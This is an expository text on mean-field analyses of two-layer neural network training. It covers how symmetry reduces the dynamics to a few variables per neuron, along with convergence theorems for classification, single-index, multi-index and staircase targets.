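To test the reduced equation, Mei and colleagues trained 800 neurons with d = 40 and Δ = 0.8, starting from Gaussian weights with lengths near 0.8. They recorded the lengths after a thousand, four million and ten million steps of stochastic gradient descent. The histograms closely matched the equation's solution, although that solution assumes infinite d and N. The lengths spread out during this run, but for Δ = 0.2 they stayed close together, and a single moving point was enough to reproduce the fall in risk.

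### When one radius is enough

The best distribution is often uniform on a single sphere, so that all neurons have the same length r*. Such a distribution is optimal exactly when ψ is lowest at r*, by the general condition for a minimizer. As d goes to infinity, it is the unique optimum for Δ below a threshold of about 0.47.

The mean response explains this threshold. For the activation used here, m(s) rises steadily from −2.5 to 2.5. It equals −1 at s ≈ 0.92 and +1 at s ≈ 2.58. Zero risk needs f₊ = 1 and f₋ = −1, and a single radius achieves both only if

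(1 + Δ)/(1 − Δ) = 2.58/0.92 ≈ 2.8,

which gives Δ ≈ 0.47 and r ≈ 1.75. For smaller Δ, the classes are too similar for any distribution of lengths to reach zero risk, and the best compromise is a single radius. For larger Δ, a single radius can push the two outputs too far apart. Mixing two different lengths corrects this and brings the risk to zero.

At finite d, Mei and colleagues checked the condition numerically. A single radius was optimal for Δ between 0.03 and 0.42 when d = 40, and between 0.02 and 0.45 when d = 80. For d = 5 and d = 10 they found no such Δ. To find the optimum when one radius is not enough, they fixed 100 radii between 0.01 and 10 and optimized the share of neurons at each. This is a convex quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. Stochastic gradient descent with 800 neurons, run once for each Δ, reached risks close to these optimal values over a wide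 range of Δ.

### From a picture to a theorem

The one-dimensional equation is simple enough that Mei and colleagues could classify all its fixed points. The slope of ψ is a combination of the slopes of m((1 + Δ)r) and m((1 − Δ)r). For this activation, the ratio of the second slope to the first increases with r, so unless both coefficients vanish, ψ is flat at no more than one positive, finite length r*. The neurons can come to rest only there or at zero, or else grow without limit. Four cases remain:

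| Outputs at the fixed point | Where the neurons are | Can training end there? |
|---|---|---|
| f₊ = 1, f₋ = −1 | Several arrangements are possible | Yes, with zero risk |
| f₊ too low, f₋ too high | All at r*, where ψ is lowest | Yes, and it is the optimum for Δ below the threshold |
| f₊ too high, f₋ too low | Some at r*, where ψ is highest | No, because r* is unstable |
| Neither output on opposite sides of its target in this way | At zero or infinitely long | No, if the risk starts below 1 |

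In the last case, neurons at zero respond with −2.5 to both classes, and infinitely long neurons respond with 2.5 on average to both, so the network gives both classes the same output, c. The risk is then ½(1 − c)² + ½(1 + c)² = 1 + c², which is at least 1. Since the risk never rises during training, training that starts with risk below 1 cannot end in this case. In the third case, starting with a bounded density of lengths keeps the neurons from collapsing onto the unstable point.

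This leads to Theorem 1 of Mei and colleagues, which holds for any fixed Δ, tolerance η and bounded initial density of lengths whose risk, in the limit of infinite d, is below 1. If d is large enough, the width N is at least C₀d and the step size is about 1/(C₀d), then with high probability stochastic gradient descent reaches a risk within η of the lowest possible. The number of steps, and hence of examples, is of order d and does not depend on the width.

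Rotational symmetry mainly saves training time. As d grows, the reduced equation approaches a fixed limiting equation, so the time T needed to come within η of the optimum does not grow with d. The factor exp(CT) in the approximation bound is then a constant, whereas in other problems it can become a power of the dimension. This constant may still be enormous. The theorem gives no numerical value for C₀, which depends on this constant, and the proof does not determine how T depends on η.

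The experiments do not directly test the theorem's sample count. The run with d = 40 used ten million examples and a step size of one millionth, far smaller than 1/d. Its start also falls outside the theorem, which needs a risk below 1. With Δ = 0.8 and all lengths near 0.8, f₊ is about 0 and f₋ is about −2.5, which gives a limiting risk of about 1.6. However, a bounded density stays bounded at every finite time, so the argument for the limiting equation still applies once the risk drops below 1.

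### When only some directions matter

In a second task, the classes differ only within a subspace of dimension k. Inside it, the standard deviation is 1 + Δ for one class and 1 − Δ for the other, as before. Outside it, the standard deviation is 1 for both. A network has to learn which directions distinguish the classes.

The data are now unchanged only by rotations within the subspace and rotations within its complement. The mean-field equation reduces to two variables per neuron, the length r₁ of the part of w inside the subspace and the length r₂ of the part outside it. When a single direction matters instead of a subspace of growing dimension, the natural variable to use in place of r₁ is s, the alignment of w with that direction.

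For large k and d − k, the response of a neuron to the two classes depends on the standard deviations

√((1 + Δ)²r₁² + r₂²) and √((1 − Δ)²r₁² + r₂²).

For a given total length, these differ most when r₂ = 0. Mei and colleagues prove that in the limit all optimal neurons lie inside the subspace, and that the lowest risk is the same as when every direction matters. Theorem 2 extends the convergence guarantee to this case, provided k is a fixed fraction of d. The number of examples is again of order d, and so is the width, although their 2019 bound removed the width's dependence on d.

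With trained output weights and offsets, the reduced equation has four variables: a, b, r₁ and r₂. Mei and colleagues tested it with 800 ReLU neurons, d = 320 and a subspace of dimension 60, so symmetry reduced 322 parameters per neuron to four. They started every a and b at 1 and drew Gaussian weight vectors with lengths near 0.8. For each of three values of Δ, the risk became very small, but only after long plateaus. The reduced equation reproduced both the plateaus and the averages of a, b and r₁, with a good match for about a million steps. They attribute the later discrepancies to finite k, d and N, and found that agreement was generally better when these were larger.

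The equation suggests a reason for one plateau. At the start, the network barely distinguishes the classes. For Δ = 0.4, for example, its outputs are about 1.05 and 1.03. Training can lower the risk quickly by bringing both outputs down towards zero, where the risk is 1. To go further it has to separate them. When both outputs are zero, the potential is

ψ = −½a(m₊ − m₋),

where m₊ and m₋ are the mean responses of a ReLU neuron to the two classes before multiplication by a. These are still nearly equal, so ψ is almost flat and the neurons move slowly until r₁ has grown.

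### Predicting a failure

Training can still fail when the problem is rotationally symmetric, but the symmetry can make the failure predictable. In the failed run described earlier, Mei and colleagues used the task in which every direction matters and deliberately chose a non-monotone activation to make w = 0 a stable resting point. The activation equals −2.5 for negative inputs, falls to −4 at 0.5, then rises to 7.5 at 1.5 and stays there.

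The mean response m(s) now decreases at first, because short weight vectors mostly reach the dip in the activation. With short weights, the network's output is near −2.5 for both classes, which is too low, so neurons move in whichever direction raises their response. Very short weight vectors shrink towards zero, while those long enough to reach past the dip grow.

With Δ = 0.5, the limiting equation puts the dividing line at a length of about 0.2 when all neurons start with the same length. In the experiment, one run started with lengths near 0.1 and the other near 0.4. The short weights shrank almost to zero, leaving a network that assigned every input to the same class and was wrong half the time. The limiting formula gives this network a risk of 1 + 2.5² = 7.25, compared with 1 for a network that always outputs zero. The longer weights grew, and that network reached a low risk. The one-dimensional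 equation tracked both runs.

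## How does a single target direction reduce training to motion on a line?

In the classification task with a relevant subspace, symmetry reduced the description of each neuron to two numbers. One number is enough if the target depends on a single direction and every weight vector has length 1. The mean-field equation then describes points moving along the interval from −1 to 1, and in the simplest case most of the solution can be written as a one-line formula.

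### From a weight vector to one number

A single-index model is a target of the form y = h(q·x), where q is a unit vector and the link function h takes a single number. Training has to find the direction q and reproduce h. We assume that every rotation leaves the input distribution unchanged, as with standard Gaussian inputs or inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. We also fix the output weights at 1 and use no offsets, so each neuron computes σ(w·x).

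To keep |w| = 1, each neuron follows only the part of −∇Ψ that is tangent to the unit sphere. In discrete steps, this amounts to rescaling every weight vector to length 1 after each update. The procedure is called projected gradient descent, or projected gradient flow in continuous time.

Now split each weight vector into a part along q and a part across it:

w = s q + √(1−s²) z.

Here s = q·w is the neuron's alignment, and z is a unit vector orthogonal to q. If the neurons start uniformly on the sphere, z is uniform over the unit vectors orthogonal to q and independent of s, and s has a density proportional to (1−s²)^((d−3)/2). A typical alignment therefore has magnitude about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000.

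Rotations that leave q fixed do not change the data or this initial distribution, so the distribution stays symmetric under them during training. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (2023) uses the same fact for Gaussian inputs. At every time, z remains uniform for each value of s, so the distribution ρ̄ of the alignments determines ρ.

The potential simplifies accordingly. V(w) depends on w only through s, so call it v(s). U(w, w′) depends only on the inner product

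w·w′ = ss′ + √(1−s²) √(1−s′²) b, with b = z·z′.

For uniform z′, the number b has a density proportional to (1−b²)^(d/2−2), as *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (2023) notes in a similar derivation. Averaging U over b gives a function u(s, s′) of the two alignments. The risk and the potential become

R = R₀ + 2∫ v(s) ρ̄(ds) + ∬ u(s, s′) ρ̄(ds) ρ̄(ds′),

ψ(s; ρ̄) = v(s) + ∫ u(s, s′) ρ̄(ds′).

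For the velocity, we need the gradient of s along the sphere. It is the tangential part of q, which is q − s w. A neuron therefore moves with velocity −ψ′(s)(q − s w), and taking the inner product with q gives

ds/dt = −(1−s²) ψ′(s; ρ̄).

This velocity lies in the plane of q and w, so z never changes. Each neuron slides along a fixed great circle through q and −q, and only its position on that circle has to be tracked. The density of alignments satisfies

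∂ρ̄/∂t = ∂/∂s [(1−s²) ρ̄ ∂ψ/∂s].

Hajjar and Chizat derive a related equation for ReLU neurons, with a single angle as its variable. They point out that this angle is also the interesting quantity, because it measures how far the neurons have adapted to the target's structure.

### A quadratic target, solved by hand

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the activation and link function are both (z² − 1)/√2. The target is then ((q·x)² − 1)/√2, which has mean 0 and variance 1.

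The polynomial z² − 1 is the second Hermite polynomial, He₂. Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated when z is a standard Gaussian number. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, use a more general identity. For unit vectors w and w′,

E[He_k(w·x) He_j(w′·x)] = k! (w·w′)^k if j = k, and 0 otherwise.

With k = 2 and the factor 1/√2 in each function, this gives

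R₀ = 1, V(w) = −s², U(w, w′) = (w·w′)².

Let m be the average of s² over the neurons. The number b has mean 0 and mean square 1/(d−1), so averaging (w·w′)² over two independent neurons gives m² + (1−m)²/(d−1). The risk is therefore

R = 1 − 2m + m² + (1−m)²/(d−1) = (1−m)² d/(d−1).

Averaging over w′ alone gives the potential,

ψ(s) = −(1−m) [s² − (1−s²)/(d−1)],

and its slope gives the velocity,

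ds/dt = 2(1−m) (d/(d−1)) s(1−s²).

Neurons with positive alignment move towards q, and those with negative alignment move towards −q. Both directions work equally well because the activation is even. Glasgow and colleagues point out that if the activation were not even, the half of the neurons that start with negative alignment might get stuck on the wrong side, and the risk might not go to zero.

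The other neurons affect a neuron's speed only through m. To exploit this, consider the ratio s/√(1−s²), which compares the part of w along q with the part across it. The derivative of log(s/√(1−s²)) with respect to s is 1/(s(1−s²)), so for a neuron with positive s

d/dt log(s/√(1−s²)) = 2(1−m) d/(d−1).

The right-hand side is the same for every neuron. At any time, all the ratios have grown by one common factor G, and a neuron that started at s₀ has

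s² = G² s₀² / (1 − s₀² + G² s₀²).

A single number, G, now describes the whole infinitely wide network.

At the start m = 1/d, which makes the growth rate exactly 2. A typical ratio begins at about 1/√d, so it reaches order one when G is about √d. At the initial rate this takes

t ≈ ½ ln √d = ¼ ln d,

or 1.7 for d = 1,000. The actual growth slows a little as m increases. The following values come from solving for G with d = 1,000, treating the initial alignments as Gaussian:

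| Time | Average squared alignment m | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 1.73 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| 2.5 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.025 |

The risk stays near 1 for a while, even though the alignments grow exponentially during this time, because an alignment that triples from 0.03 to 0.09 barely changes the output.

Neurons that start unusually close to perpendicular lag only slightly. At the initial rate, a neuron with one tenth of the typical alignment needs only ½ ln 10, or about 1.2 units of time, to reach the typical starting alignment. When the information exponent (the lowest positive degree in the target's Hermite expansion) is 2, as it is here, Glasgow and colleagues therefore describe the neurons as escaping at roughly the same time. For higher exponents, the escape times are much more spread out.

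The end of training is slower than the middle. Every velocity contains the factor 1 − m, so the neurons that have already reached ±q slow down the rest. For large d, 1 − m eventually falls roughly like 1/(2t), where t is the time since the escape, and the risk falls like 1/(4t²) instead of exponentially.

### What N random neurons change

The formulas above assume that z is exactly uniform, which is impossible in a finite network. The earlier formula for the excess risk of N independent draws gives the effect of this on the initial risk. Here U(w, w) = 1, and U averages 1/d over two independent neurons, so the expected initial risk exceeds the symmetric value, 1 − 1/d, by (1 − 1/d)/N. In any dimension, the expected initial risk is therefore twice the symmetric value for one neuron and 0.1% above it for 1,000 neurons.

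This small error can still grow during training, because the instability that multiplies a typical alignment by about √d can also amplify deviations from the symmetric path.

### When the link function differs from the activation

In the quadratic example, the network could represent the target by moving every neuron to ±q. If the link function differs from the activation, the neurons have to end up at a mixture of alignments. Mahankali, Haochen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent*, prove that training finds such a mixture. (NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, the fixed kernel of lazy training.)

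Several earlier guarantees for single-index targets rely on altered training procedures. One method took a single large gradient step and then trained only the output layer. Others trained just one neuron, which can reach zero risk only if the link function equals the activation. Mahankali and colleagues train all the hidden neurons together by projected gradient flow from start to finish. They also bound the width and number of examples that a finite network needs.

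Their inputs are uniform on the unit sphere, and the activation and link function are polynomials of degree 4. The link function is also even. On a sphere, Legendre polynomials take over the role of Hermite polynomials. These are the d-dimensional versions, which reduce to the textbook ones for d = 3. The two that matter are

P₂(s) = (d s² − 1)/(d − 1),

P₄(s) = [(d+2)(d+4) s⁴ − (6d+12) s² + 3]/(d² − 1).

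Both equal 1 at s = 1. In high dimension and for alignments well above 1/√d, they are close to s² and s⁴. Let P̄ₖ be the polynomial Pₖ rescaled so that P̄ₖ(q·x) has mean square 1. Then expand both functions:

σ(s) = Σ σₖ P̄ₖ(s), h(s) = Σ hₖ P̄ₖ(s).

The expansion is useful because of how Legendre polynomials behave under averaging. Take a neuron with alignment s and average P̄ₖ(w·x) over all directions of z. The result is Pₖ(s) P̄ₖ(q·x). For a symmetric distribution of neurons, the output is therefore

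f(x) = Σ σₖ E[Pₖ(s)] P̄ₖ(q·x),

where E averages over the neurons. The network's output depends on x only through q·x, and the distribution of alignments sets the coefficient of each polynomial. Because different P̄ₖ are uncorrelated, the risk is a sum of squares:

R = Σ (σₖ E[Pₖ(s)] − hₖ)².

This is Lemma 4.2 of the paper, apart from a factor of ½ in its definition of the loss. It holds for any activation and link function with such expansions, not just for polynomials of degree 4.

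### Learning as matching two moments

Two simplifications remove most of the terms. The distribution of s starts symmetric about zero and stays so (Lemma 4.3), which makes the averages of P₁ and P₃ vanish. The constant terms σ₀ and h₀ are assumed to be zero. Writing γ₂ = h₂/σ₂ and γ₄ = h₄/σ₄ leaves

R = σ₂² D₂² + σ₄² D₄², with D₂ = E[P₂(s)] − γ₂ and D₄ = E[P₄(s)] − γ₄.

In high dimension, learning the target thus means arranging the neurons so that E[s²] ≈ γ₂ and E[s⁴] ≈ γ₄. Since s² lies between 0 and 1, such an arrangement can exist only if

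γ₂² ≤ γ₄ ≤ γ₂ ≤ 1.

The first inequality holds because the mean square of any quantity, here s², is at least the square of its mean. The second holds because s⁴ never exceeds s². Mahankali and colleagues show that if the inequalities are strict and d is large enough, some network fits the target exactly.

If γ₂ = 0.1 and γ₄ = 0.03, one solution is for a third of the neurons to have alignments of about ±0.55 and the rest to have alignment 0. Many other distributions have the same two moments and give the same function. The neurons cannot all have the same |s|, because then E[s⁴] would equal (E[s²])², which is 0.01 instead of 0.03.

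The neurons can reach these moments only by interacting. Some analyses simplify training by dropping the interaction term U and keeping only V, the pull of the target. With positive γ₂ and γ₄, that pull alone would drive nearly every neuron to ±q, where both moments equal 1. Glasgow and colleagues note that such analyses cannot establish learning when the link function is unknown.

The potential for this problem is ψ(s) = σ₂² D₂ P₂(s) + σ₄² D₄ P₄(s), and substituting it into the general velocity formula gives

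ds/dt = −(1−s²) [σ₂² D₂ P₂′(s) + σ₄² D₄ P₄′(s)]
≈ −(1−s²) [2σ₂² D₂ s + 4σ₄² D₄ s³].

This is Lemma 4.4. The approximation changes the coefficients of s and s³ by relative amounts of order 1/d. The signs of the errors D₂ and D₄ determine the direction of motion. When both moments are too small, both errors are negative and both terms push neurons away from s = 0. When only one moment is too small, the two terms oppose each other.

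### Three phases

Mahankali and colleagues divide training according to the size of the alignments and the signs of D₂ and D₄.

At the start the alignments are of order 1/√d, so D₂ ≈ −γ₂ and D₄ ≈ −γ₄. The cubic term is negligible, and every alignment grows at a rate of about 2σ₂²γ₂. As in the quadratic example, almost all neurons grow by the same factor. The paper compares this phase to the power method, which finds a matrix's dominant direction by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix. The phase ends when a neuron that started at (log d)/√d reaches 1/log d. This phase lasts for a time of order (log d)/(σ₂²γ₂), and the risk changes little during it.

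These boundaries are meaningful only in very high dimension, because they imply growth by a factor of about √d/(log d)², which is less than 1 for d = 1,000 and exceeds 1 only above about d = 5,500. The mechanism does not depend on these boundaries, as the table for the quadratic example shows.

In the second phase, D₂ and D₄ are still negative, but most alignments are now large enough to affect the output. The two terms in the velocity reinforce each other, and the risk falls quickly until one of the moments reaches its target value.

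The initial alignments are nearly Gaussian. While they remain small, they grow by a common factor, which preserves this shape and keeps E[s⁴] ≈ 3(E[s²])². So for very small γ₂, the second moment reaches its target first if γ₄ is above roughly 3γ₂², and the fourth moment does if γ₄ is below it.

The third phase begins with one moment correct and the other still too small. The quadratic and cubic terms now have opposite signs, so their sum can be zero at some alignment r between 0 and 1. If neurons gathered at r, training would stall.

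### The point where all neurons share one alignment

Suppose every neuron has |s| = r. For large d, the velocity vanishes if

σ₂²(r² − γ₂) + 2σ₄² r²(r⁴ − γ₄) = 0.

The left side is negative for small r and positive at r = 1, so there is always a solution in between. With σ₂ = σ₄ = 1, γ₂ = 0.1 and γ₄ = 0.03, the solution is r ≈ 0.32. The second moment is then slightly too large, at 0.104, and the fourth is much too small, at 0.011. The risk is about 0.0004, or 3.5% of its starting value of 0.0109, and this remaining error would never disappear.

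Near this point the velocity is approximately

ds/dt ≈ 4σ₄² |D₄| (1−s²) s (s² − r²).

Neurons above r move up and those below r move down, so the stationary point is unstable. This is expected, because the fourth moment rises relative to the second only if the neurons spread out. But instability alone gives no time bound, because neurons that arrived tightly bunched around r could take very long to separate.

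The distance between two alignments is a poor way to measure this bunching, since it can shrink when both neurons approach 0 or 1. Mahankali and colleagues instead use the potential function

Φ(s) = log(s/√(1−s²)),

the logarithm of the ratio that solved the quadratic example. (This "potential" is a device for the proof and is unrelated to Ψ.) Its derivative, 1/(s(1−s²)), cancels the factors of the velocity that vanish at 0 and 1:

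dΦ/dt ≈ −2σ₂² D₂ − 4σ₄² D₄ s².

For two neurons with alignments 0 < s < s′, subtracting the two equations removes the first term:

d/dt [Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] ≈ −4σ₄² D₄ (s′² − s²).

As long as D₄ is negative or zero, the gap in Φ can't shrink. The quadratic example had no D₄ term, so the gap stayed constant.

The random start keeps the network away from the bad stationary point. For a nearly Gaussian start, |s|/√(1−s²) is about 3.6 times as large at the upper quartile of |s| as at the lower quartile. Neurons moving on a line cannot overtake each other, so the same two neurons mark the quartiles throughout training, and the factor stays at 3.6 or more while D₄ ≤ 0. If |s| were 0.32 at the lower quartile, it would have to be at least 0.78 at the upper quartile.

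### Completing the argument

When the second moment reaches its target first, D₂ stays non-negative and D₄ stays non-positive from then on. The gaps in Φ persist, so the neurons cannot all be close to r. They might still move slowly because they are close to 0 or ±1, where the velocity also vanishes.

The moments rule out nearly all neurons being close to 0 or ±1. If they were, a share of order γ₂ would have to be near ±1 to make E[s²] at least γ₂. Those neurons alone would contribute order γ₂ to E[s⁴], but E[s⁴] is at most about γ₄, which the paper assumes to be of order γ₂². This is a contradiction when γ₂ is small, so a definite share of the neurons keeps moving. The risk falls at twice the mean squared speed, and the proof bounds this rate below by a multiple of the current risk, so the risk decays exponentially.

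If the fourth moment reaches its target first, the signs are reversed. Neurons are drawn towards r from both sides, and the gaps in Φ shrink. The moments prevent the neurons from all collapsing onto r. If all neurons were near r, E[s²] ≤ γ₂ would imply that E[s⁴] is at most about γ₂², but E[s⁴] has to be at least about γ₄. The paper assumes γ₄ ≥ 1.1γ₂² so that these two bounds are incompatible.

Controlling the neurons near 0 and ±1 is again the harder task. Because the gaps in Φ are shrinking, the bulk of the neurons must move together, so if one of them were extremely close to 0 or 1, all of them would be. That would make the fourth moment too small near 0 and the second moment too large near 1. A few neurons outside the bulk may linger near ±1, but they leave exponentially fast once r is below ½, and the proof shows that r cannot stay above ½ for long.

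### The time bound and its assumptions

Theorem 3.3 combines these steps for an infinitely wide network trained on the population risk from a uniform start. Let T be the first time at which R ≤ (σ₂² + σ₄²)ε². Then, up to a universal constant,

T ≤ (log d)/(σ₂²γ₂) + [(log log d)²⁰/(σ₂² ε γ₂⁸)] log(γ₂/ε).

The first term covers the initial growth of the alignments, and the second covers the rest of training. The tolerance ε matters only when it is below γ₂, because the initial risk is already about σ₂²γ₂² + σ₄²γ₄².

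The theorem makes the following assumptions about the two functions and the dimension:

- The link function has no odd terms, and the constant terms of both functions are zero.
- σ₂² and σ₄² are within a constant factor of each other.
- γ₄ is at least 1.1γ₂² and at most a constant times γ₂².
- γ₂ is smaller than some fixed constant, and d is larger than another.

The condition on σ₂ and σ₄ is modeled on ReLU, whose degree-2 and degree-4 coefficients are both of order 1/√d. Coefficients of this size make the first term of the bound of order d log d instead of log d, because inputs of length 1 produce small gradients. Requiring γ₂ to be small rules out the easy case in which nearly all neurons end up pointing along ±q, as well as link functions as close to the activation as the one in the quadratic example. Mahankali and colleagues expect that their method could handle γ₄ = γ₂² with some changes.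 A target with γ₂ = 0 and γ₄ ≠ 0 would need a substantially different analysis, because the initial growth comes from the quadratic term.

The theorem shows that, for very large d and fixed coefficients, training time need grow only logarithmically with dimension. It does not give a usable estimate of the training time for any particular network. For d = 1,000, log d is about 7 while (log log d)²⁰ is about 500,000, and for γ₂ = 0.1 the factor 1/γ₂⁸ is 100 million. Even without that factor, log d overtakes (log log d)²⁰ only when log d exceeds about 10³⁹. The large powers come from worst-case estimates of how many neurons are moving and how fast, so they may not reflect the actual training time.

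## What remains when the target depends on several directions?

When the target depends only on q·x, we need to track just one number per neuron. In a multi-index model, the target is y = h(x_H), where x_H is the projection of x onto a subspace H spanned by k directions. Rotations that leave every point of H fixed do not change the problem, so we can still eliminate most of the d dimensions. But a neuron's orientation within H now matters, and for some targets symmetry prevents the network from learning all of h.

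### An angle and a direction

Hajjar and Chizat work out the reduced equation for ReLU neurons without offsets, with inputs uniform on the unit sphere. All weights are trained. The weight vectors start uniformly distributed on the unit sphere, and the output weights start at +1 or −1 with equal probability, so each neuron's output weight a and weight vector w satisfy |a| = |w| at all times. The distributions of mass over neuron directions, ν⁺ for positive output weights and ν⁻ for negative ones, then fully describe the network.

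Write the direction of a neuron as

u = cos θ e + sin θ z,

where θ, between 0 and 90 degrees, is the angle between the neuron and H, e is a unit vector in H, and z is a unit vector perpendicular to H. For k = 1, e is either q or −q, and cos θ is the absolute value of the alignment s. Symmetry keeps z uniform and independent of the rest. It also makes the correlation between a neuron's direction and the current error the same for every z, so this correlation is a function of θ and e alone:

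G(θ, e) = E[(y − f(x)) max(cos θ e·x + sin θ z·x, 0)].

A neuron with a positive output weight then moves according to

dθ/dt = ∂G/∂θ, de/dt = (1/cos²θ) ∇ₑG,

and its mass grows at the relative rate 2G. For a negative output weight, all three signs are reversed. The factor 1/cos²θ appears because a nearly perpendicular neuron has only a small component in H, so a small movement can turn e a long way.

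By Lemma 4.2 of the paper, the distributions of θ and e, one for each sign of the output weight, determine both G and the network's output, so the equation is closed. Its k variables are the angle θ and the k − 1 coordinates needed to specify e. For d = 1,000 and k = 2, that is two variables instead of the 999 needed to specify a direction on the full sphere.

### When only the angle remains

If the target is also unchanged by rotations within H, then e stays uniform too. Hajjar and Chizat's example is the length of the projection, y = |x_H|. When k = 1, this is |q·x|, the target solved by hand earlier, but in more dimensions. Theorem 4.3 reduces training to an equation for the single variable θ.

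The starting density of θ is proportional to

cos^(k−1) θ · sin^(d−k−1) θ.

Each factor comes from the area of a sphere. At angle θ, the part of u inside H lies on a sphere of radius cos θ in k dimensions, whose area is proportional to cos^(k−1) θ. The perpendicular part lies on a sphere of radius sin θ in d − k dimensions, whose area gives the other factor. When d is much larger than k, the second factor dominates and the neurons concentrate near 90 degrees. For k = 5, the density peaks at about 68 degrees if d = 30 and at about 86 degrees if d = 1,000. Half of the mass starts with positive output weights and half with negative ones.

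Let φ be the angle between the input and H. The output becomes

f(x) = |x| ∫ κ(θ, φ) (τ⁺ − τ⁻)(dθ),

where τ⁺ and τ⁻ are the distributions of mass over angles for the two signs. The function κ(θ, φ) is the average of max(r cos θ cos φ + r′ sin θ sin φ, 0), with r and r′ the first coordinates of random unit vectors in k and d − k dimensions.

The simplest perfect fit has all the positive mass at θ = 0 and no negative mass. The required amount of positive mass is

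α = 2√π Γ((k+1)/2) / Γ(k/2),

with Γ the gamma function. This is 2 for k = 1 and 16/3 for k = 5. Training from the random start therefore has to multiply the positive mass by about 11 when k = 5, as well as turn the neurons towards H.

### Do the neurons end up in the subspace?

At any finite time, some neurons still point out of H, so the output can depend on |x_⊥|, the length of the part of x perpendicular to H, even though the target does not. Hajjar and Chizat measured this dependence in a full network with d = 20, k = 5 and 1,024 neurons, trained on 256 fresh examples per step. They moved the input from a fixed point in H in a direction perpendicular to H and plotted the output against the distance. The output varied with the distance, but less and less as training went on.

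They then simulated the one-dimensional equation for d = 30 and k = 5, using 1,024 particles, each with an angle and a mass. The positive particles gathered near 0 degrees and the negative ones near 90 degrees. At first, the masses quickly approached their expected values while the angles hardly changed. Then the positive mass rose above α and slowly kept rising, and from around then the angles converged quickly.

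Hajjar and Chizat could not tell whether the excess mass was an artefact of finite width and finite steps. They reran the simulation with steps 250 times smaller, and the excess persisted. A short calculation suggests that the limiting equation itself produces some excess. A neuron's response, averaged over the sphere of inputs, is the same whatever the neuron's direction, so the network's average output depends only on the positive mass minus the negative mass. The average output equals the target's average exactly when this difference is α. The difference can reach α before any neuron has turned, and the positive mass then exceeds α as long as some negative mass remains.

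The angles change slowly at first because, before training, a neuron inside H correlates only slightly more strongly with |x_H| than a perpendicular one does (about 10% more if k = 5). All positive neurons therefore gain mass at similar rates, and the pull towards H is weak by comparison.

Hajjar and Chizat conjecture that the positive neurons converge to H and the negative mass vanishes, but they could not prove it. The global convergence theorem of Chizat and Bach does not imply the conjecture, because even if the distribution converges, the theorem does not rule out limits in which positive and negative neurons outside H cancel each other. No later proof has been found, so the conjecture still appears to be open.

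A related effect, in which neurons align with a few directions early in training, is better understood. When the initial weights are very small, the output is close to zero at first, so each neuron moves almost independently of the others. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) describes how a large number of ReLU neurons then align, and gives an example in which they point in only three directions after 3,000 steps. This happens in the first phase of training, whereas the conjecture concerns the limit of long training.

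### An odd target leaves only a linear fit

For an odd target, as shown earlier, the output of a ReLU network without offsets is linear at all times: f(x) = v·x with

v = ½ ∫ a w ρ(dθ).

The neurons still interact, so v does not follow ordinary gradient descent for linear regression. Differentiating the product a w gives

dv/dt = M E[(y − v·x) x], with M = ¼ [∫ w wᵀ ρ(dθ) + I ∫ a² ρ(dθ)],

where I is the identity matrix. The average on the right is the direction that linear regression would follow, and the matrix M distorts it as the neurons stretch. Hajjar and Chizat compared the two paths numerically, using 1,024 neurons, and found them close but different.

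To prove exponential convergence, they show that M cannot shrink to zero. Because |a| = |w|, the length of v is at most half the average of a². If that average became very small, v would return to near zero, where it started, and the risk would return to near its initial value. But the risk falls at the start and never rises again. So from some time t₀ on, the average of a² exceeds some positive number, and the excess risk over the best linear fit falls at least as fast as

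exp(−2ηλ(t − t₀)).

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of E[x xᵀ], which is 1/d for inputs on the unit sphere, and η is a positive constant whose size the theorem does not give.

The quality of the best linear fit depends on the target. For y = (q·x)³ in high dimension, the fit accounts for about 60% of the mean square of y, but for y = x₁x₂x₃ it accounts for none, because this product is uncorrelated with every coordinate. For the product target, the average E[(y − v·x) x] is zero from the start, so no neuron ever moves in the infinitely wide network.

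Adding offsets removes this limitation, because the odd part of the output is then generally nonlinear. But even if a network can represent x₁x₂x₃, training may be unable to find it.

### Staircases of products

*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) studies this obstacle for inputs whose d coordinates are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The target depends only on an unknown set of k coordinates. Any such target is a weighted sum of products of distinct coordinates.

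These inputs have no rotational symmetry, but flipping the sign of an irrelevant coordinate changes neither the problem nor, in the mean-field limit, the network's output. Each coordinate is 1 or −1, so the output cannot depend on the irrelevant ones, whereas on the sphere it can depend on |x_⊥|, which varies. In high dimension, the irrelevant weights affect a neuron only through their total length, so k + 2 numbers describe the neuron: its output weight, its k relevant weights and this length.

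The relevant weights start at about 1/√d, so in the limit of large d every neuron starts with relevant weights of exactly zero. Abbe and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn a target if and only if the limiting equation, starting from these zero weights, can bring the risk arbitrarily close to zero. The result applies to networks trained on each example once, for a time that does not grow with d. The learning rates and weight decay may depend on the target.

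A relevant weight moves according to

dwᵢ/dt = a E[(y − f(x)) σ′(w·x) xᵢ].

The first example is the target y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with the irrelevant weights also starting at zero for simplicity. The target correlates with x₁, so w₁ grows in proportion to t. Once w₁ is non-zero, σ′(w·x) varies with x₁, so the term x₁x₂ makes w₂ grow in proportion to t². Together, w₁ and w₂ make σ′(w·x) vary with x₁x₂, so the term x₁x₂x₃ makes w₃ grow in proportion to t⁴. Abbe and colleagues prove that targets of this form are learnable if σ is smooth enough and σ and its first k derivatives are non-zero at zero.

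Removing the middle term leaves y = x₁ + x₁x₂x₃. As before, w₁ grows. But while w₂ and w₃ are zero, neither f nor σ′(w·x) depends on x₂ or x₃, so each term in dw₂/dt is the average of a function of x₁ times x₁x₂ or x₁x₃. These averages are zero, and the same holds for dw₃/dt. Both weights therefore stay at zero, and the network never learns the product x₁x₂x₃. The risk starts at 2 if the initial output is zero, and never falls below 1.

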